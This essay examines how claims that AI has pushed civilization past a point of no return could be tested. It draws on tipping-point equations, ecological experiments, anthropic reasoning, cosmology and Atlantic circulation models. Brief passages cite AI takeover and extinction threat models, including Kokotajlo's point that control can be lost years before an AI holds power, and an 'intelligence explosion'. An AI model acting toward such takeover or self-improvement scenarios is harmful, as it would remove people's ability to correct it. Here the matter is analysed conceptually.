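# Testing claims of AI points of no return when there is only one civilization

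## What "point of no return" can mean

A point of no return is a stage in a process after which the earlier situation cannot return. The phrase comes from air navigation, where it means the point on a long flight over water beyond which the aircraft no longer has enough fuel to get back to the airfield it left. Ecologists and climate scientists use the phrase for lakes, forests and ice sheets, often interchangeably with "tipping point". In recent years, researchers, company executives and campaigners have warned that artificial intelligence is taking civilization past a point of no return, or has already done so.

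Claims about AI points of no return are hard to check. An ecologist who suspects that a lake has tipped can compare it with other lakes, or stop the pollution and see whether the water clears. But there is no second civilization to compare with ours, and we can't readily undo the spread of AI across it. How much we can learn from evidence therefore depends on the exact claim, and "point of no return" can mean several different things. *From Critical Transitions to Sustainability Transformations* (Krueger, Halder et al., 2026) reviews eleven cases, from magnets and epidemics to lakes and energy systems, and criticizes researchers' loose use of the vocabulary. Some definitions of a tipping point allow gradual change, while others require a feedback, a threshold and a new state that persists. The review concludes that abruptness alone is neither necessary nor sufficient for a tipping point.

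### An equation with two resting places

Most of the basic notions fit into one short equation:

dx/dt = r + x − x³

Here x is the state variable, the quantity that is supposed to tip, such as the murkiness of a lake or how badly a country's doctors diagnose without software. The driver, r, is an outside condition that affects x but is not affected by it, such as the amount of fertilizer washing into the lake. The speed at which x changes is dx/dt. The term +x is a feedback because it pushes x further from zero, and pushes harder the further x has already moved. The term −x³ opposes this movement and dominates once x is large. The units are arbitrary. Kohler, Wunderling and colleagues (2021), in *Complex networks of interacting stochastic tipping elements*, take this equation as the usual description of a system that can tip.

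When r is 0, the right-hand side is zero at x = −1, 0 and +1, so x does not change at those values. If x is moved from −1 to −0.9, the right-hand side becomes −0.17 and x falls back. The state at −1 is therefore stable, meaning that x returns to it after a small disturbance. The same is true of +1. The state at 0 is unstable, because x rises to +1 if it starts at 0.1 and falls to −1 if it starts at −0.1. The system thus has two alternative stable states under the same outside conditions, which is called bistability, and the unstable state is the boundary between them.

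As r increases slowly, the lower stable state rises from −1 and the watershed falls from 0. At r = √(4/27), about 0.385, they meet near x = −0.58 and both disappear. This value of the driver is a fold, which *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* (2026) likewise defines as the point where a stable and an unstable equilibrium collide and annihilate one another. The upper stable state disappears at a second fold, at r ≈ −0.385, so two stable states exist only between the folds.

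Once r passes 0.385, only the upper state is left, and x jumps to it. At r = 0.5, x settles at about 1.19. If r then returns to 0, x settles at +1 rather than −1, because the upper state still exists there. It drops to the lower state only when r falls below −0.385. This is hysteresis, which means the driver must go back further than the point of the jump before the old state returns. *Resilience of networks to environmental stress* (2017), which uses nearly the same equation, notes that in practice a system that collapsed at one level of stress recovers only at a lower one.

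### A rival with one resting place

A jump is not enough to show any of this. Take a second equation:

dx/dt = S(r) − x

S(r) is a steep S-shaped curve centred on r = 0.385, such as S(r) = −1 + 2.19/(1 + e^(−100(r − 0.385))). This curve is close to −1 for low r and close to 1.19 for high r, and nearly all of the rise happens between r = 0.35 and r = 0.42. For any value of r, x moves toward S(r), the only stable state. This is a steep one-state response. Ice and water behave roughly like this, because the change at the freezing point is abrupt but warming the ice reverses it.

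The table takes both equations through the same course of r, with time for x to settle at every step.

| Driver r | x in the cubic equation | x in the one-state equation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | −1 | −1 |
| 0.2 | −0.88 | −1 |
| 0.5 | 1.19 | 1.19 |
| 0.2 | 1.09 | −1 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 |
| −0.5 | −1.19 | −1 |
| 0 | −1 | −1 |

While r rises, an observer with ordinary measurement error could hardly tell the two apart. The difference becomes clear only when r falls, and it is then as large as the jump itself. *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems* (Scheffer and Carpenter, 2003) draws the same contrast for real ecosystems and warns that a significant jump in a record does not necessarily imply alternative stable states.

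They also warn that a slow response can look like hysteresis. If r drops suddenly from 0.5 to 0 in the one-state equation, x is still at −0.19 one unit of time later and takes about five units to come within 0.02 of −1. Someone who measured too early would report that the change had not reversed.

### Chance, speed and delay

Real systems also suffer random shocks. If x starts on the watershed with r = 0, chance decides whether it ends at −1 or at +1. A realization is one actual run of a process that could have gone otherwise. Kohler and colleagues simulated networks of linked tipping systems and could measure the spread of their results across 50 realizations. Their small networks occasionally tipped in the direction opposite to the initial push. A single realization could not have shown that this was the exception, and we have only one realization of world history.

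A shock that carries x over the watershed causes a jump even when r is far from a fold. Changing r too quickly can also cause one. *Tipping Phenomena and Points of No Return in Ecosystems* (O'Keeffe and Wieczorek, 2019) analyses a model of plants and grazing animals in which the grazers thrive if plant growth rises slowly but die out if it rises too fast, even if the driver crosses no fold. *Tipping points in open systems* (2011) gives an example of this rate-induced tipping in a system with only one stable state.

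Return is still possible for a while after r crosses the fold. Suppose x sits at −1 and r goes from 0 to 0.5 in one step. The old state no longer exists, but x takes about 5 units of time to reach 0. If r returns to 0 before then, x goes back to −1, whereas a slightly later reversal leaves x at +1. If r rises only to 0.4, barely past the fold, it can be reversed in time for about 17 units.

O'Keeffe and Wieczorek make this distinction exact by looking at how large a change in the driver is and how fast it comes. A combination of size and speed is a "point of return" if the system tips when the driver stays at its new level but not when the driver reverses. It is a "point of no return" if the system tips either way. In some cases the reversal itself tips a system that would otherwise have been safe. *Target atmospheric CO2* (2008) had already distinguished a "tipping level" of climate forcing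 (the outside push on the climate's energy balance) from the point of no return. Oceans and ice sheets respond slowly, so forcing can exceed the tipping level and still fall back before irreversible change begins.

### Four claims under one phrase

The meaning closest to ecology is a fold, the driver value at which one stable state disappears and the system jumps to another. For example, an overloaded boat can capsize when one more passenger steps to the rail, and it does not right itself when that passenger steps back. An AI claim of this kind would be that firms that hand enough work to AI lose the staff who used to train newcomers, so cutting AI use back to its former level would not restore the lost skill.

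Runaway growth concerns the pace of change, not where it ends. Suppose a change of size 1 passes through a feedback loop and causes a further change of size g, the loop gain. Over many rounds, the total is 1 + g + g² + g³ + … With g = 0.5 the total approaches 2, and with g = 0.9 it approaches 10. If g is above 1, each round adds more than the one before, and the change accelerates without further pushing. This is why a microphone howls when it is too close to its own loudspeaker. Alex Turner, a former Google DeepMind scientist, made a claim of this kind when he warned of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve themselves (NDTV Profit, *Sounding the Alarm*, 2026).

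Once a system enters an absorbing state, its probability of leaving is zero at every later moment, whatever the value of the driver. A gambler who has lost all his money and cannot borrow is in one. The upper state of the cubic equation is not absorbing, because a low enough r moves the system out of it. Extinction is absorbing in the grazing model because the herd's growth equals its size multiplied by a rate, so a herd of zero stays at zero however much the plants grow. In a real meadow, a farmer could bring animals from the next valley, so whether extinction is absorbing depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. For the human species, there is no outside population to bring in. Human extinction is the AI claim of this kind, and *The Problem* (2024), a position statement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), invokes that risk in its case against building smarter-than-human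 AI.

In the remaining sense, the one aviators use, a point of no return is a last-chance point, the moment after which a named group can no longer change the outcome, even if nothing visible has happened yet. An aircraft, for example, passes it without any change in height or speed. The point also depends on the particular crew and how much fuel they have, so sending a tanker aircraft to meet them would move it.

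In *The date of AI Takeover is not the day the AI takes over*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo uses "point of no return" this way, to mean the day when people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. That day might come years before any AI holds political power. In one of his examples, a superhuman system is still confined, but nobody knows how to give it safe goals and rivals are about to build and release their own. In another, AI is so profitable that political opposition blocks any slowdown. In a third, persuasion tools have made public debate so tribal that no government will take the risk seriously. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton also made a last-chance claim when he warned that the US Congress has "maybe a year" left to act, as quoted in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*.

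### Why one does not bring the others

Runaway growth in an epidemic can be reversed. In the simplest model of a disease that leaves no immunity, which Krueger and colleagues describe, the outcome depends on the reproduction number, the average number of people whom one case infects when everyone is still susceptible. If it is 2, cases multiply faster and faster at first, then level off once half the population is infected, because by then half of all contacts are with people who already have the disease. If the number then falls below 1, the infection dies out. The model produces runaway growth but contains no fold, and the high level of infection lasts only as long as the high reproduction number that causes it.

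Folds and runaway growth are related. During the jump in the cubic equation, x passes through the range from −0.58 to +0.58, where each increase in x speeds up the next. But a system can rest at −1 indefinitely, with a fold some distance away and nothing growing. And a system that has crossed the fold and jumped can still be brought back if someone can push r below −0.385.

Extinction requires neither a fold nor acceleration. A colony of 40 birds that loses two a year is gone in 20 years. Extinction also does not require that anyone once had a last chance to prevent it. The dinosaurs reached an absorbing state, and no group was ever able to prevent that.

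The last-chance point is the hardest of the four to detect, because it can pass with almost no change in the state variable. Suppose r in the cubic equation rises by 0.01 a year from 0, and some group can stop the rise only until r reaches 0.1. When the group loses that power, x is −0.95, compared with −1 at the start, and the fold is still more than 28 years away. Every measurement of x would look reassuring. The loss may not be final, since a different group may still be able to bring r down.

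### What to look for in each case

Suppose the share of a country's hiring decisions made by people falls from 80% to 20% in two years. A fold would produce such a drop, but so would a steep one-state response, a runaway loop that later levels off, or a sudden change in the driver, such as a new law. Telling these apart requires other kinds of observations.

If the claim is a fold, the key evidence is two different states under the same value of the driver. Researchers can observe this when the driver returns to its old value but the state does not, or when systems with different histories settle into different states under the same conditions. Ecologists' experimental tests rely on this evidence, so they need reversals and replicates (independent copies of the system, treated alike).

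Runaway growth takes less evidence to establish, because a loop gain above 1 can be observed in a single system while the growth is under way, without any reversal. The fact that AI helps to build better AI shows that a loop exists, but not whether its gain g is 0.3 or 1.3. Scheffer and Carpenter similarly note that positive feedbacks produce alternative stable states only if they are strong enough. If growth later flattens, that is evidence against a forecast of endless acceleration, but not against the claim that the loop ran away for a time.

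A single escape would refute the claim that a state is absorbing, but no length of time without an escape can prove it. After human extinction, nobody would be left to record the result. The argument therefore has to rest on the mechanism that prevents escape, as it does for the herd with no animals left.

A last-chance point depends mostly on what the named group can do, how long each action takes to work, and how fast the process is moving meanwhile, rather than on the state variable. The claim is also partly counterfactual, because it concerns what would have happened if the group had acted a year later than it did. Kokotajlo himself allows that influence might decline over several years, and that the decline may have begun long ago. In that case, there is a rate at which a particular group is losing influence but no single date to find.

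## Why one civilization cannot supply the standard proof

Ecologists have strict experimental tests for whether a system can tip at a fold. Nobody can readily run these tests on a whole civilization, which leads to a general argument against claims that AI has pushed ours past one:

1. If AI has pushed civilization past a fold, then civilization has alternative stable states.
2. Only an experiment can demonstrate alternative stable states.
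3. Every suitable experiment needs either replicates or a deliberate change to the system.
4. Civilization has no replicates.
5. Nobody can make the necessary change to civilization as a whole.
6. So nobody can demonstrate that AI has pushed civilization past a fold.

Premise 1 follows from the definition of a fold. Claims about runaway growth, extinction or a last-chance point don't imply alternative stable states, so the argument doesn't apply to them. The remaining premises depend on what the experiments involve.

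### Four tests and their results

*Direct experimental evidence for alternative stable states* (Schröder, Persson and De Roos, 2005) reviews 35 experiments on ecological systems, from flasks of algae to whole lakes, and accepts four kinds of experiment as conclusive.

In a discontinuity test, the experimenter raises the driver until the system jumps, then lowers it again, slowly enough for the system to settle at every step. If the system jumps back at a different value, it has two stable states between those two values. Only one experiment in the review did this conclusively. It used a one-litre culture of baker's yeast, and the driver was the flow rate of fresh liquid through the vessel. The yeast switched between a steady state and regular oscillations, and did not switch back at the flow rate where it had first switched.

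In a non-recovery test, the experimenter disturbs the state without changing the driver, then waits to see whether the earlier state returns. On the coast of Hudson Bay, for example, grazing geese had stripped parts of a salt marsh bare. Researchers kept the geese out for 13 years, and the plants did not come back.

In a divergence test, the experimenter starts several copies of a system in different states under the same conditions. One team put floating and submerged water plants into eight-litre tanks in different proportions. Which kind took over depended on the starting mixture. In a random divergence test, all the copies start in the same state, and any differences between them arise by chance. In one such experiment, some tanks of water fleas and algae went into one kind of population cycle and some into another.

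| Test | What the experimenter does | Systems needed | Two states found | None found | Inconclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuity | Moves the driver up and back down | One | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Non-recovery | Disturbs the state, then waits | One | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| Divergence | Starts copies in different states | Several | 6 | 2 | 5 |
| Random divergence | Starts copies in the same state | Several | 3 | 1 | 1 |

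Thirteen experiments found alternative stable states, 8 found none, and 14 were inconclusive, mostly because they ended too soon. Of the conclusive experiments, 10 of 12 in the laboratory found alternative stable states, but only 3 of 9 in the field did. Schröder and colleagues could not determine why the results differed. Laboratory researchers mostly used small organisms that breed quickly, and a laboratory keeps out the weather and other disturbances that may prevent two states from forming. Field experiments are also harder to do well.

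The only conclusive test for alternative stable states in whole ecosystems was negative. Researchers removed fish from small Dutch lakes to clear the water, and even the most stable of the lakes eventually turned murky again. Experimental evidence is therefore scarcest for large, open systems, and it gives no reason to presume either that something as large as a civilization has alternative stable states or that it lacks them.

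### Whether only an experiment will do

Ecologists have reasons for the high standard in premise 2. Scheffer and Carpenter reviewed the signs that researchers look for in field data, such as a jump over time or a set of lakes that falls into two distinct groups, and each sign has other possible explanations. The lakes, for example, may fall into two groups only because the factor driving their state does. Scheffer and Carpenter concluded that field data can give good indications of alternative stable states but can never be conclusive. Statistical tests for jumps also need long records with many shifts, but the record of AI's effect on civilization contains at most one.

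Confident claims from observation have failed before. The ecologist J. P. Sutherland watched barnacles, sponges and other sea animals settle on submerged plates and form different communities. In 1974 he called multiple stable points "an undeniable reality". *Towards a unified framework for multiple stable states in ecological systems* recounts that he could not replicate the result. Schröder and colleagues count his study as negative because the contrasting communities did not last long enough.

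Even ecologists can't always meet this standard. The *Unified framework* review finds decisive experiments largely infeasible for the systems that interest ecologists most, because of their size and because of conservation and ethical constraints. Researchers often compare many patches of land or reef at one moment as a substitute for a long record of one patch. This method works only if the patches share the same conditions and have had time to settle, and coral reefs, according to the review, are unlikely to be in true equilibrium. Satellite data on tropical forest and savanna show two distinct levels of tree cover at intermediate rainfall, but researchers still disagree about whether these are two stable states or the result of differences between the sites.

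So premise 2 is reasonable if "demonstrate" means to prove beyond serious dispute. It would be too strict as a condition for believing a claim at all, since it would also rule out much of what ecologists believe about lakes and forests.

### What a lack of replicates rules out

Premise 4 is true of the present global civilization, and it rules out both kinds of divergence test. A biologist with a single vessel could empty it, refill it and start again, but nobody can restart history. Individual countries are at best partial substitutes for separate civilizations, because they trade with and copy one another.

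The discontinuity and non-recovery tests need only one system, and they account for 9 of the 21 conclusive experiments in the review. The discontinuity test has to raise and then lower conditions in the same system, to see whether it jumps back at a different point. Separate copies held at different levels can't show this, so Schröder and colleagues rejected as a test an experiment that set different nutrient levels in separate tanks of water plants.

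Replicates would still be useful as controls. Suppose governments cut AI use back to its level of ten years earlier and human skills did not return. The population would have aged and schools would have changed during those ten years, and either change could explain the result. Researchers could estimate these other effects if they had a second civilization that had never adopted AI. Without one, they would have to show that no important condition had changed.

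### Reversing AI, or disturbing civilization

The argument therefore rests mainly on premise 5. How well that premise holds for the discontinuity test depends on the driver. If the driver is the amount of AI in use, governments could in principle reduce it by shutting down data centres. Nearly all governments would have to agree, bear the cost and keep to the agreement for years, but the politics and expense could change. If the driver is the knowledge of how to build AI, reversing it is close to impossible, because the methods are in published papers, copies of trained models are on privately owned computers around the world, and engineers can't unlearn what they know.

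A war or severe solar storm that cut AI use worldwide would be a poor natural experiment. It would also damage power grids, trade and schools, so nobody could tell which of the later effects came from losing AI.

A non-recovery test would require someone to push civilization out of its present state while leaving AI as it is. Nobody could justify wrecking courts or universities to see whether they recover, but some disturbances would be harmless. Suppose AI has eroded doctors' ability to diagnose without it. Health services could give every doctor a year of practice without AI and then let them use it as before. If unaided skill stayed high through later generations of doctors, with AI use back at its old level, that would be good evidence of two stable states.

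A relapse would tell us much less, because there might be only one stable state, or the training might have been too weak to move skill across the boundary between two. Schröder and colleagues could largely set this worry aside for the experiments they reviewed, because the researchers had usually removed a species completely or cleared the whole site. A year of training is a much weaker intervention. Premise 5 is thus too sweeping, although nobody has run even a benign test of this kind on a global scale.

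### A driver that civilization makes itself

Even a successful reversal would be hard to interpret, because the tests assume that the system does not affect its driver. A lake, for example, does not affect how much fertilizer runs into it. But companies, universities and governments produce AI capability at a rate that depends on profits, laws and skills that AI is changing. Schröder and colleagues treat any factor coupled to the system in this way as part of the system.

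They make an exception for coupled factors that change very slowly. Scheffer and Carpenter explain that only the relative speed matters. Plankton in a lake grow and die so much faster than fish stocks change that a researcher can treat the fish as a fixed outside condition, even though the two affect each other. Likewise, the collapse of vegetation in the Sahara may have taken a century, but this was fast compared with the change in the Earth's orbit that drove it.

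New AI systems appear every few months, whereas a law or a school curriculum takes years to change, and training a surgeon takes more than a decade. Under the ecologists' rule, one would therefore have to treat institutions as the fixed background and AI capability as the state variable. People who warn that AI will tip society usually assign these roles the other way round.

Alternative stable states are still possible. AI and institutions could together form a system with two stable combinations, but the driver would then have to be something outside both. Another way around the problem is to study a smaller system, such as a small country that builds no AI of its own. For that country, AI capability is an outside condition, or nearly so. Schröder and colleagues also allow a weakly coupled factor to stand in for the driver if other influences mostly control that factor.

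Coupling between a fast and a slow part of a system can also produce a cycle, in which the system jumps one way and later jumps back without outside intervention. Outbreaks of spruce budworm, an insect that attacks northern forests, may follow this pattern. Similarly, a sudden loss of human skill might slowly build support for restrictions on AI that later bring the skill back. An observer who saw only the loss could wrongly conclude that it was permanent.

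### How long a state must last

Schröder and colleagues also require the new state to maintain itself until all of its original members have been replaced at least once, so lasting a few years is not enough in itself. They measure this by the life span of the longest-lived species in the experiment. Otherwise, a community may seem stable only because its first members are still alive. Scheffer and Carpenter give the example of sea animals that colonize a surface in one wave and occupy it until they die of old age. Unless new animals of the same kind replace them, the surface is not in an alternative stable state.

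Whether a change looks permanent can depend on how long a study lasts. In one experiment in the review, researchers fenced cattle out of land where shrubs had replaced grass. The grass had not recovered after 20 years, but it had recovered on land without cattle for 39 years. Anyone who stopped at 20 years could have wrongly reported a point of no return.

A complete turnover of a human population takes a lifetime. AI chatbots came into mass use at the end of 2022, so people have had less than four years of experience with them, about a twentieth of an 80-year life. Schröder and colleagues rejected an experiment that removed fish from a 110-square-kilometre lake and had run for three years, a third of a turnover for fish that live about ten years.

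A shorter measure may suit some claims. If the claim concerns a skill at work, the relevant people are those who learned it before AI, and most of them will have retired in about 40 years. If the claim is that competition forces firms to hand decisions to AI, the members are firms, and the test would be whether new firms, unconstrained by old contracts or software, also end up handing decisions to AI. In trades where firms open and close quickly, that test might take a decade.

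Turnover among officeholders is less convincing evidence. One election can replace every minister while the electorate and civil service stay the same, so a policy that survives the election may only reflect what voters and civil servants already wanted.

None of these shorter measures meets the ecologists' rule, because people are part of the system and many outlive the firms and governments they belong to. Schröder and colleagues do allow that a part of a system with fast turnover can be in one of two nearly stable states while the slower parts are still changing. A study of firms could therefore support a claim about firms under present conditions, but the state it found might disappear once a generation that grew up with AI takes over.

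The comparison with organisms also has a limit. A firm can replace all its staff and keep the same software, and a constitution can outlast everyone who voted for it. If software and constitutions count as members of a civilization, even a human lifetime is too short for all the members to be replaced.

### Outcomes that leave no observers

Some of the outcomes people fear from AI would leave nobody to do the research, which may distort the historical record. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) analyses this problem for natural disasters such as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes. In its example, an eruption has a 50% chance of happening in a given period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Among 200 planets in this position, the eruption would strike 100, and people would survive on 10 of those. Of the 110 planets still inhabited, only 10, or about 9%,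 would have an eruption in their past. Inhabitants who took 9% as the true chance would underestimate it by a factor of 5.5. If nobody could survive the eruption, no inhabited planet would have one in its past, however common eruptions were.

Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that our survival is evidence that fatal events are rare. Suppose a planet has survived 11 periods with one eruption, and its chance of an eruption in each period is either 1/2 or 1/11. The planet would have about a 39% chance of surviving all 11 periods at the lower rate and a 0.14% chance at the higher one, so its survival favours the lower rate by about 280 to 1. Among planets that survive, a record with exactly one eruption is about four times as probable at the higher rate. The combined evidence still favours the lower rate, which matches the planet's record, by about 70 to 1. Thomas concludes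 that, over a long history, the observed frequency is a reliable guide.

Thomas's reply seems right for volcanoes, where the record covers many similar periods, but it gives little reassurance about AI. Suppose the arrival of powerful AI is a single trial, with a chance of extinction of either 1/2 or 1/11. Surviving it would favour the lower figure by only 1.8 to 1. The next generation of AI would be more capable and therefore a different trial, so even this weak evidence might not apply to it. Our survival so far is weak evidence mainly because the trials are few and unlike one another, and less because of the missing observers.

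### What the upward path is worth

We can use Bayes's rule to work out how much we learn from watching AI spread and human skills fall. Suppose someone gives a 30% probability to a fold model of the decline and 70% to a steep one-state response. Their odds after seeing the evidence equal their prior odds, 30 to 70, multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if there is a fold divided by its probability if there is only one state.

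If both models predict the observed decline equally well, the ratio is 1, so the odds stay at 30 to 70 and the probability stays at 30%, however large the decline is. If the evidence were three times as probable under the fold model, the odds would become 90 to 70 and the probability would rise to 56%.

In practice the ratio is rarely exactly 1. On the way up, at a driver value of 0.2, the two equations compared earlier predict a state of −0.88 with a fold and −1 without one. If measurement errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, a reading of −0.88 gives a likelihood ratio of 1.08, which raises the probability of a fold from 30% to 32%. On the way back down, the predictions at the same driver value are 1.09 with a fold and −1 without one, so a single reading of 1.09 would favour the fold by more than 30 billion to 1. In a real case, doubts about the models and the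 measurements would keep the odds far below that, but the comparison shows why ecologists put so much effort into reversals.

The jump itself may be more informative than the settled readings before and after it. Scheffer and Carpenter mention a statistical method that relies on the fact that a system speeds up as it moves away from an unstable state. If the driver steps from 0 to 0.5 and stays there, the state in the cubic equation slows at first and then accelerates through the middle of the jump, whereas in the one-state equation it moves fastest at the start and slows steadily. A decline in skill that sped up while AI stayed the same would therefore be evidence for a fold. But AI is changing, and a decline that sped up because AI was improving faster would look much the same.

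### How far the conclusion reaches

With its premises corrected, the argument still supports the limited conclusion that nobody can currently use any of the four tests to show that AI has pushed global civilization past a fold. This is partly because there is no second civilization, but also because AI is hard to reverse and entangled with the society that makes it, and because a test would take decades.

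The claim could still be true. The eight negative results in the review came from the same kinds of test as the positive ones, so the same obstacles prevent anyone from showing that civilization can go back. Schröder and colleagues place the burden of proof on whoever investigates a particular system, but they see no reason to assume that large natural systems are less prone to alternative stable states just because researchers can't experiment on them.

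The claim is still meaningful. "Unaided diagnostic skill would stay low even if hospitals cut their use of AI to its 2020 level" describes a definite outcome, whether or not anyone ever makes the cut. Evidence short of a demonstration can change the odds between the two models if it is more probable under one than the other.

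## How cosmology and climate science study a single object

Cosmologists have only one universe to study, and climate scientists have only one Earth. Neither group can rerun its object from the start, yet both have reached conclusions that few of their colleagues dispute. Having only one civilization may therefore be less of an obstacle than the ecologists' tests suggest, though much depends on what these scientists use in place of replicates.

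### A single history

The philosopher Karl Popper raised the problem for human history in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), where he argued against the idea that social scientists can discover laws of history and use them to predict the future. He accepted that causal laws, such as those of mechanics and heredity, govern the evolution of life and of societies. But he argued that a description of the whole process is "only a singular historical statement", because it reports something that happened once. Someone who had carefully watched one caterpillar, and had never seen another, could not predict that it would become a butterfly.

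Popper distinguished laws from trends. A trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, and people who mistake it for a law tend not to ask what would end it. If people make a smaller share of decisions every year, that is a trend, and however long it continues, it cannot establish that the share will never be able to rise again. Popper still thought that experiments on society were possible, and he favoured small, reversible changes because people can trace their effects.

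The cosmologist George Ellis found similar difficulties in physics. Ellis (2008), in *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology*, sets out four theses about the uniqueness of the universe:

1. Nobody can experiment on the universe, because nobody can run it again under altered conditions.
2. Nobody can compare it with other universes.
3. A "law" that applies to only one object is questionable, since the only possible check is whether it agrees with that object.
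4. The concept of probability is problematic for an object that nobody can compare with any other.

Geologists can't rerun the history of the Rio Grande, but they can compare it with other rivers. Ellis therefore applies the limit on experiments to geology and evolutionary biology, but not the limit on comparisons. Global civilization is a borderline case because others may exist on distant planets, though we have never observed one. In practice, people who study it are like cosmologists, who can neither rerun the universe nor compare it with others.

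Ellis notes that one can apply Bayesian probability to a single object, but that the result depends on one's prior assumptions. The evidence that took someone from 30% to 56% in the earlier example would take someone who starts at 5% to only 14%. If the evidence were 1,000 times as probable under a fold as without one, both people would end above 98% and their starting points would hardly matter, but nobody has evidence that strong about AI.

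Cosmologists face the same limit when they study the faint temperature ripples in the background radiation left over from the early universe. Their theory predicts the average strength of the ripples at each angular size, but not where any particular ripple will be, so they compare our sky with an imaginary collection of universes that all follow the theory. If a sky provides n independent measurements at a given size, chance alone typically makes the measured strength differ from the prediction by a fraction √(2/n). This fraction is 63% at the largest useful size, where n is 5, and falls to 3% for ripples about a fifth of a degree across, where n is about 2,000.

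The large ripples in the sky are weaker than expected. Ellis reports that some cosmologists attribute this to chance and others think it needs an explanation. More precise telescopes can't settle the matter, because there are no more large ripples to measure. Claims about AI also differ in how many measurements can test them. Millions of workers and thousands of firms provide many measurements, although they influence one another and so aren't fully independent. There is only one case for testing a claim about a jump by civilization as a whole.

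### Laws tested elsewhere

The philosopher Chris Smeenk, in *Philosophy of Cosmology*, replies that Ellis's argument overlooks how scientists test laws. Most of the laws that cosmologists use concern gravity, light and nuclear reactions, which operate in every part of the universe, so one universe provides many instances of them. Ellis's doubt has more force against a law about the universe as a whole, such as the physicist Roger Penrose's proposal that the universe must have begun in a very smooth state.

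A single instance can test a law many times. Astronomers first calculated the orbit of Mars from the pull of the Sun. They then added the pull of other planets and got a closer match, using the same law of gravity at each step. Any of these refinements could have failed. For this reason, Smeenk's *The Logic of Cosmology Revisited* calls the number of instances a "red herring". The standard argument against testing laws on a single universe assumes that scientists already have all the facts about it.

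This part of the reply also applies to civilization. Suppose a model predicts that doctors will lose diagnostic skill because software handles the routine cases they used to practise on. It should also predict which specialties will lose skill first, and whether doctors who trained before the software arrived will keep theirs longer. Researchers can check these predictions one after another in a single history.

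Cosmologists also measure the same quantity in unrelated ways. Between about 3 and 20 minutes after the big bang, the universe was at the right temperature for nuclear reactions to produce deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Physicists know the rates of those reactions from laboratory experiments. The amount of deuterium that survived depends sensitively on the density of ordinary matter, so astronomers can calculate the density from the amount of deuterium. They can also calculate it from the ripples in the background radiation, which date from hundreds of thousands of years later. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Cosmology* (2017), the two methods agree within observational error, and current measurements fix the density to about 1%. The methods have different sources of error, so a mistake in one would be unlikely to produce the value given by the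 other.

Such a comparison can also reveal a problem that one method alone would not. Measurements of relatively nearby objects give an expansion rate for the universe of about 73 kilometres per second per megaparsec (a megaparsec is 3.3 million light years), whereas measurements of the background radiation give about 67. Either one of the methods has an undetected error or the standard theory is incomplete.

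Cosmology is much less secure where it lacks independently tested physics. Many cosmologists believe that the universe went through inflation, a very brief period of extremely rapid expansion. Early versions of the theory relied on fields that particle physicists had proposed for other reasons, but later versions left the properties of the field open. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, without constraints on the field, a theorist can build a version to match any chosen history of the early universe. Models of AI and society have the same weakness, because a modeller who is free to choose how fast skill decays and how strongly firms copy one another can make the modelled country tip or remain stable.

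Building up from local laws also requires that the whole have little effect on its parts, and civilization may not meet that condition. Smeenk, in *Philosophical Aspects of Cosmology*, explains that the approach has succeeded because the universe at large has little effect on physics at small scales. This happens to be true of our universe but need not have been. If gravity in the solar system depended on the properties of the whole universe, physicists could not simply apply the law they had tested here to distant galaxies.

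In a society, the whole often affects the parts. A hospital that loses its skilled diagnosticians to AI can hire replacements from hospitals that still train them, but if every hospital has adopted AI, there may be nobody to hire. Recovery could therefore be easy in a trial at one hospital, but that result would be a poor guide to what would happen if the whole country tried to go back. Smeenk concludes that the main obstacle in cosmology is access to evidence, and that uniqueness may make that obstacle worse. Civilization is easier to observe than the early universe, but a part measured in isolation may behave differently once everything around it has changed.

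### Two states of the Atlantic

The Atlantic overturning circulation is a closer comparison, because the claim is that it has a fold. Surface currents carry warm, salty water into the North Atlantic, where it cools, becomes dense enough to sink and returns south at depth. Climate scientists worry that extra rain and meltwater could dilute the northern water until it no longer sinks. There is only one such circulation, and nobody can add that much fresh water to the North Atlantic as an experiment.

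The oceanographer Henry Stommel described the mechanism in *Thermohaline Convection with Two Stable Regimes of Flow* (1961). He reduced the ocean to two connected boxes of water, one warm and one cold. If the temperature difference between them stays constant, a simplified version of his model is:

ds/dt = f − |1 − s| s

Here f is the supply of fresh water to the northern box, and s is the resulting difference in salinity between the boxes. In suitable units, the flow between the boxes is 1 − s, where 1 is the effect of temperature, which drives the circulation, and s is the effect of salinity, which opposes it. The last term is the rate at which the flow evens out the salinity. It uses the absolute value of the flow because water mixes the boxes in whichever direction it flows.

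In this feedback, a weaker flow carries less salt north, so the northern water becomes fresher and lighter, which weakens the flow further. At f = 0.2, the model has two stable states, one with a flow of 0.72 and one with a weak reversed flow of −0.17, separated by an unstable state at 0.28. The strong state disappears at a fold at f = 0.25, where the flow is still 0.5, and the circulation then collapses to about −0.21. Returning f to 0.2 does not restore the strong flow. It comes back only once f falls below 0, which would mean that the northern box was losing fresh water overall.

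This equation is more credible than the cubic one introduced earlier because more of it comes from tested physics. Laboratory measurements show how temperature and salt affect the density of seawater, and salt does not appear or vanish as water moves. The weak point is the assumption that flow is proportional to the density difference, since wind and the shape of the ocean floor also affect flow. Climate scientists have therefore looked for the same behaviour in more realistic models.

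Climate scientists have carried out the discontinuity test from ecology on computer models of the ocean. In *Thermohaline Circulation Hysteresis*, Rahmstorf and colleagues (2005) slowly raised and lowered the supply of fresh water to the North Atlantic in 11 models of intermediate complexity, and all 11 showed hysteresis. Van Westen and Dijkstra (2023) did the same with a full-scale climate model, over 4,400 model years, in *Asymmetry of AMOC Hysteresis in a State-of-the-Art Global Climate Model*. The Atlantic circulation collapsed and recovered at supplies that differed by about 400,000 cubic metres per second, roughly twice the flow of the Amazon.

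Past climate provides evidence that does not depend on these models. Ice cores from Greenland record about 25 abrupt warmings during the last ice age, some of them by 10°C or more within decades. Ocean sediments link many of these warmings to shifts in the Atlantic circulation. Although these shifts all happened in the same ocean, observing many of them is far more informative than observing one.

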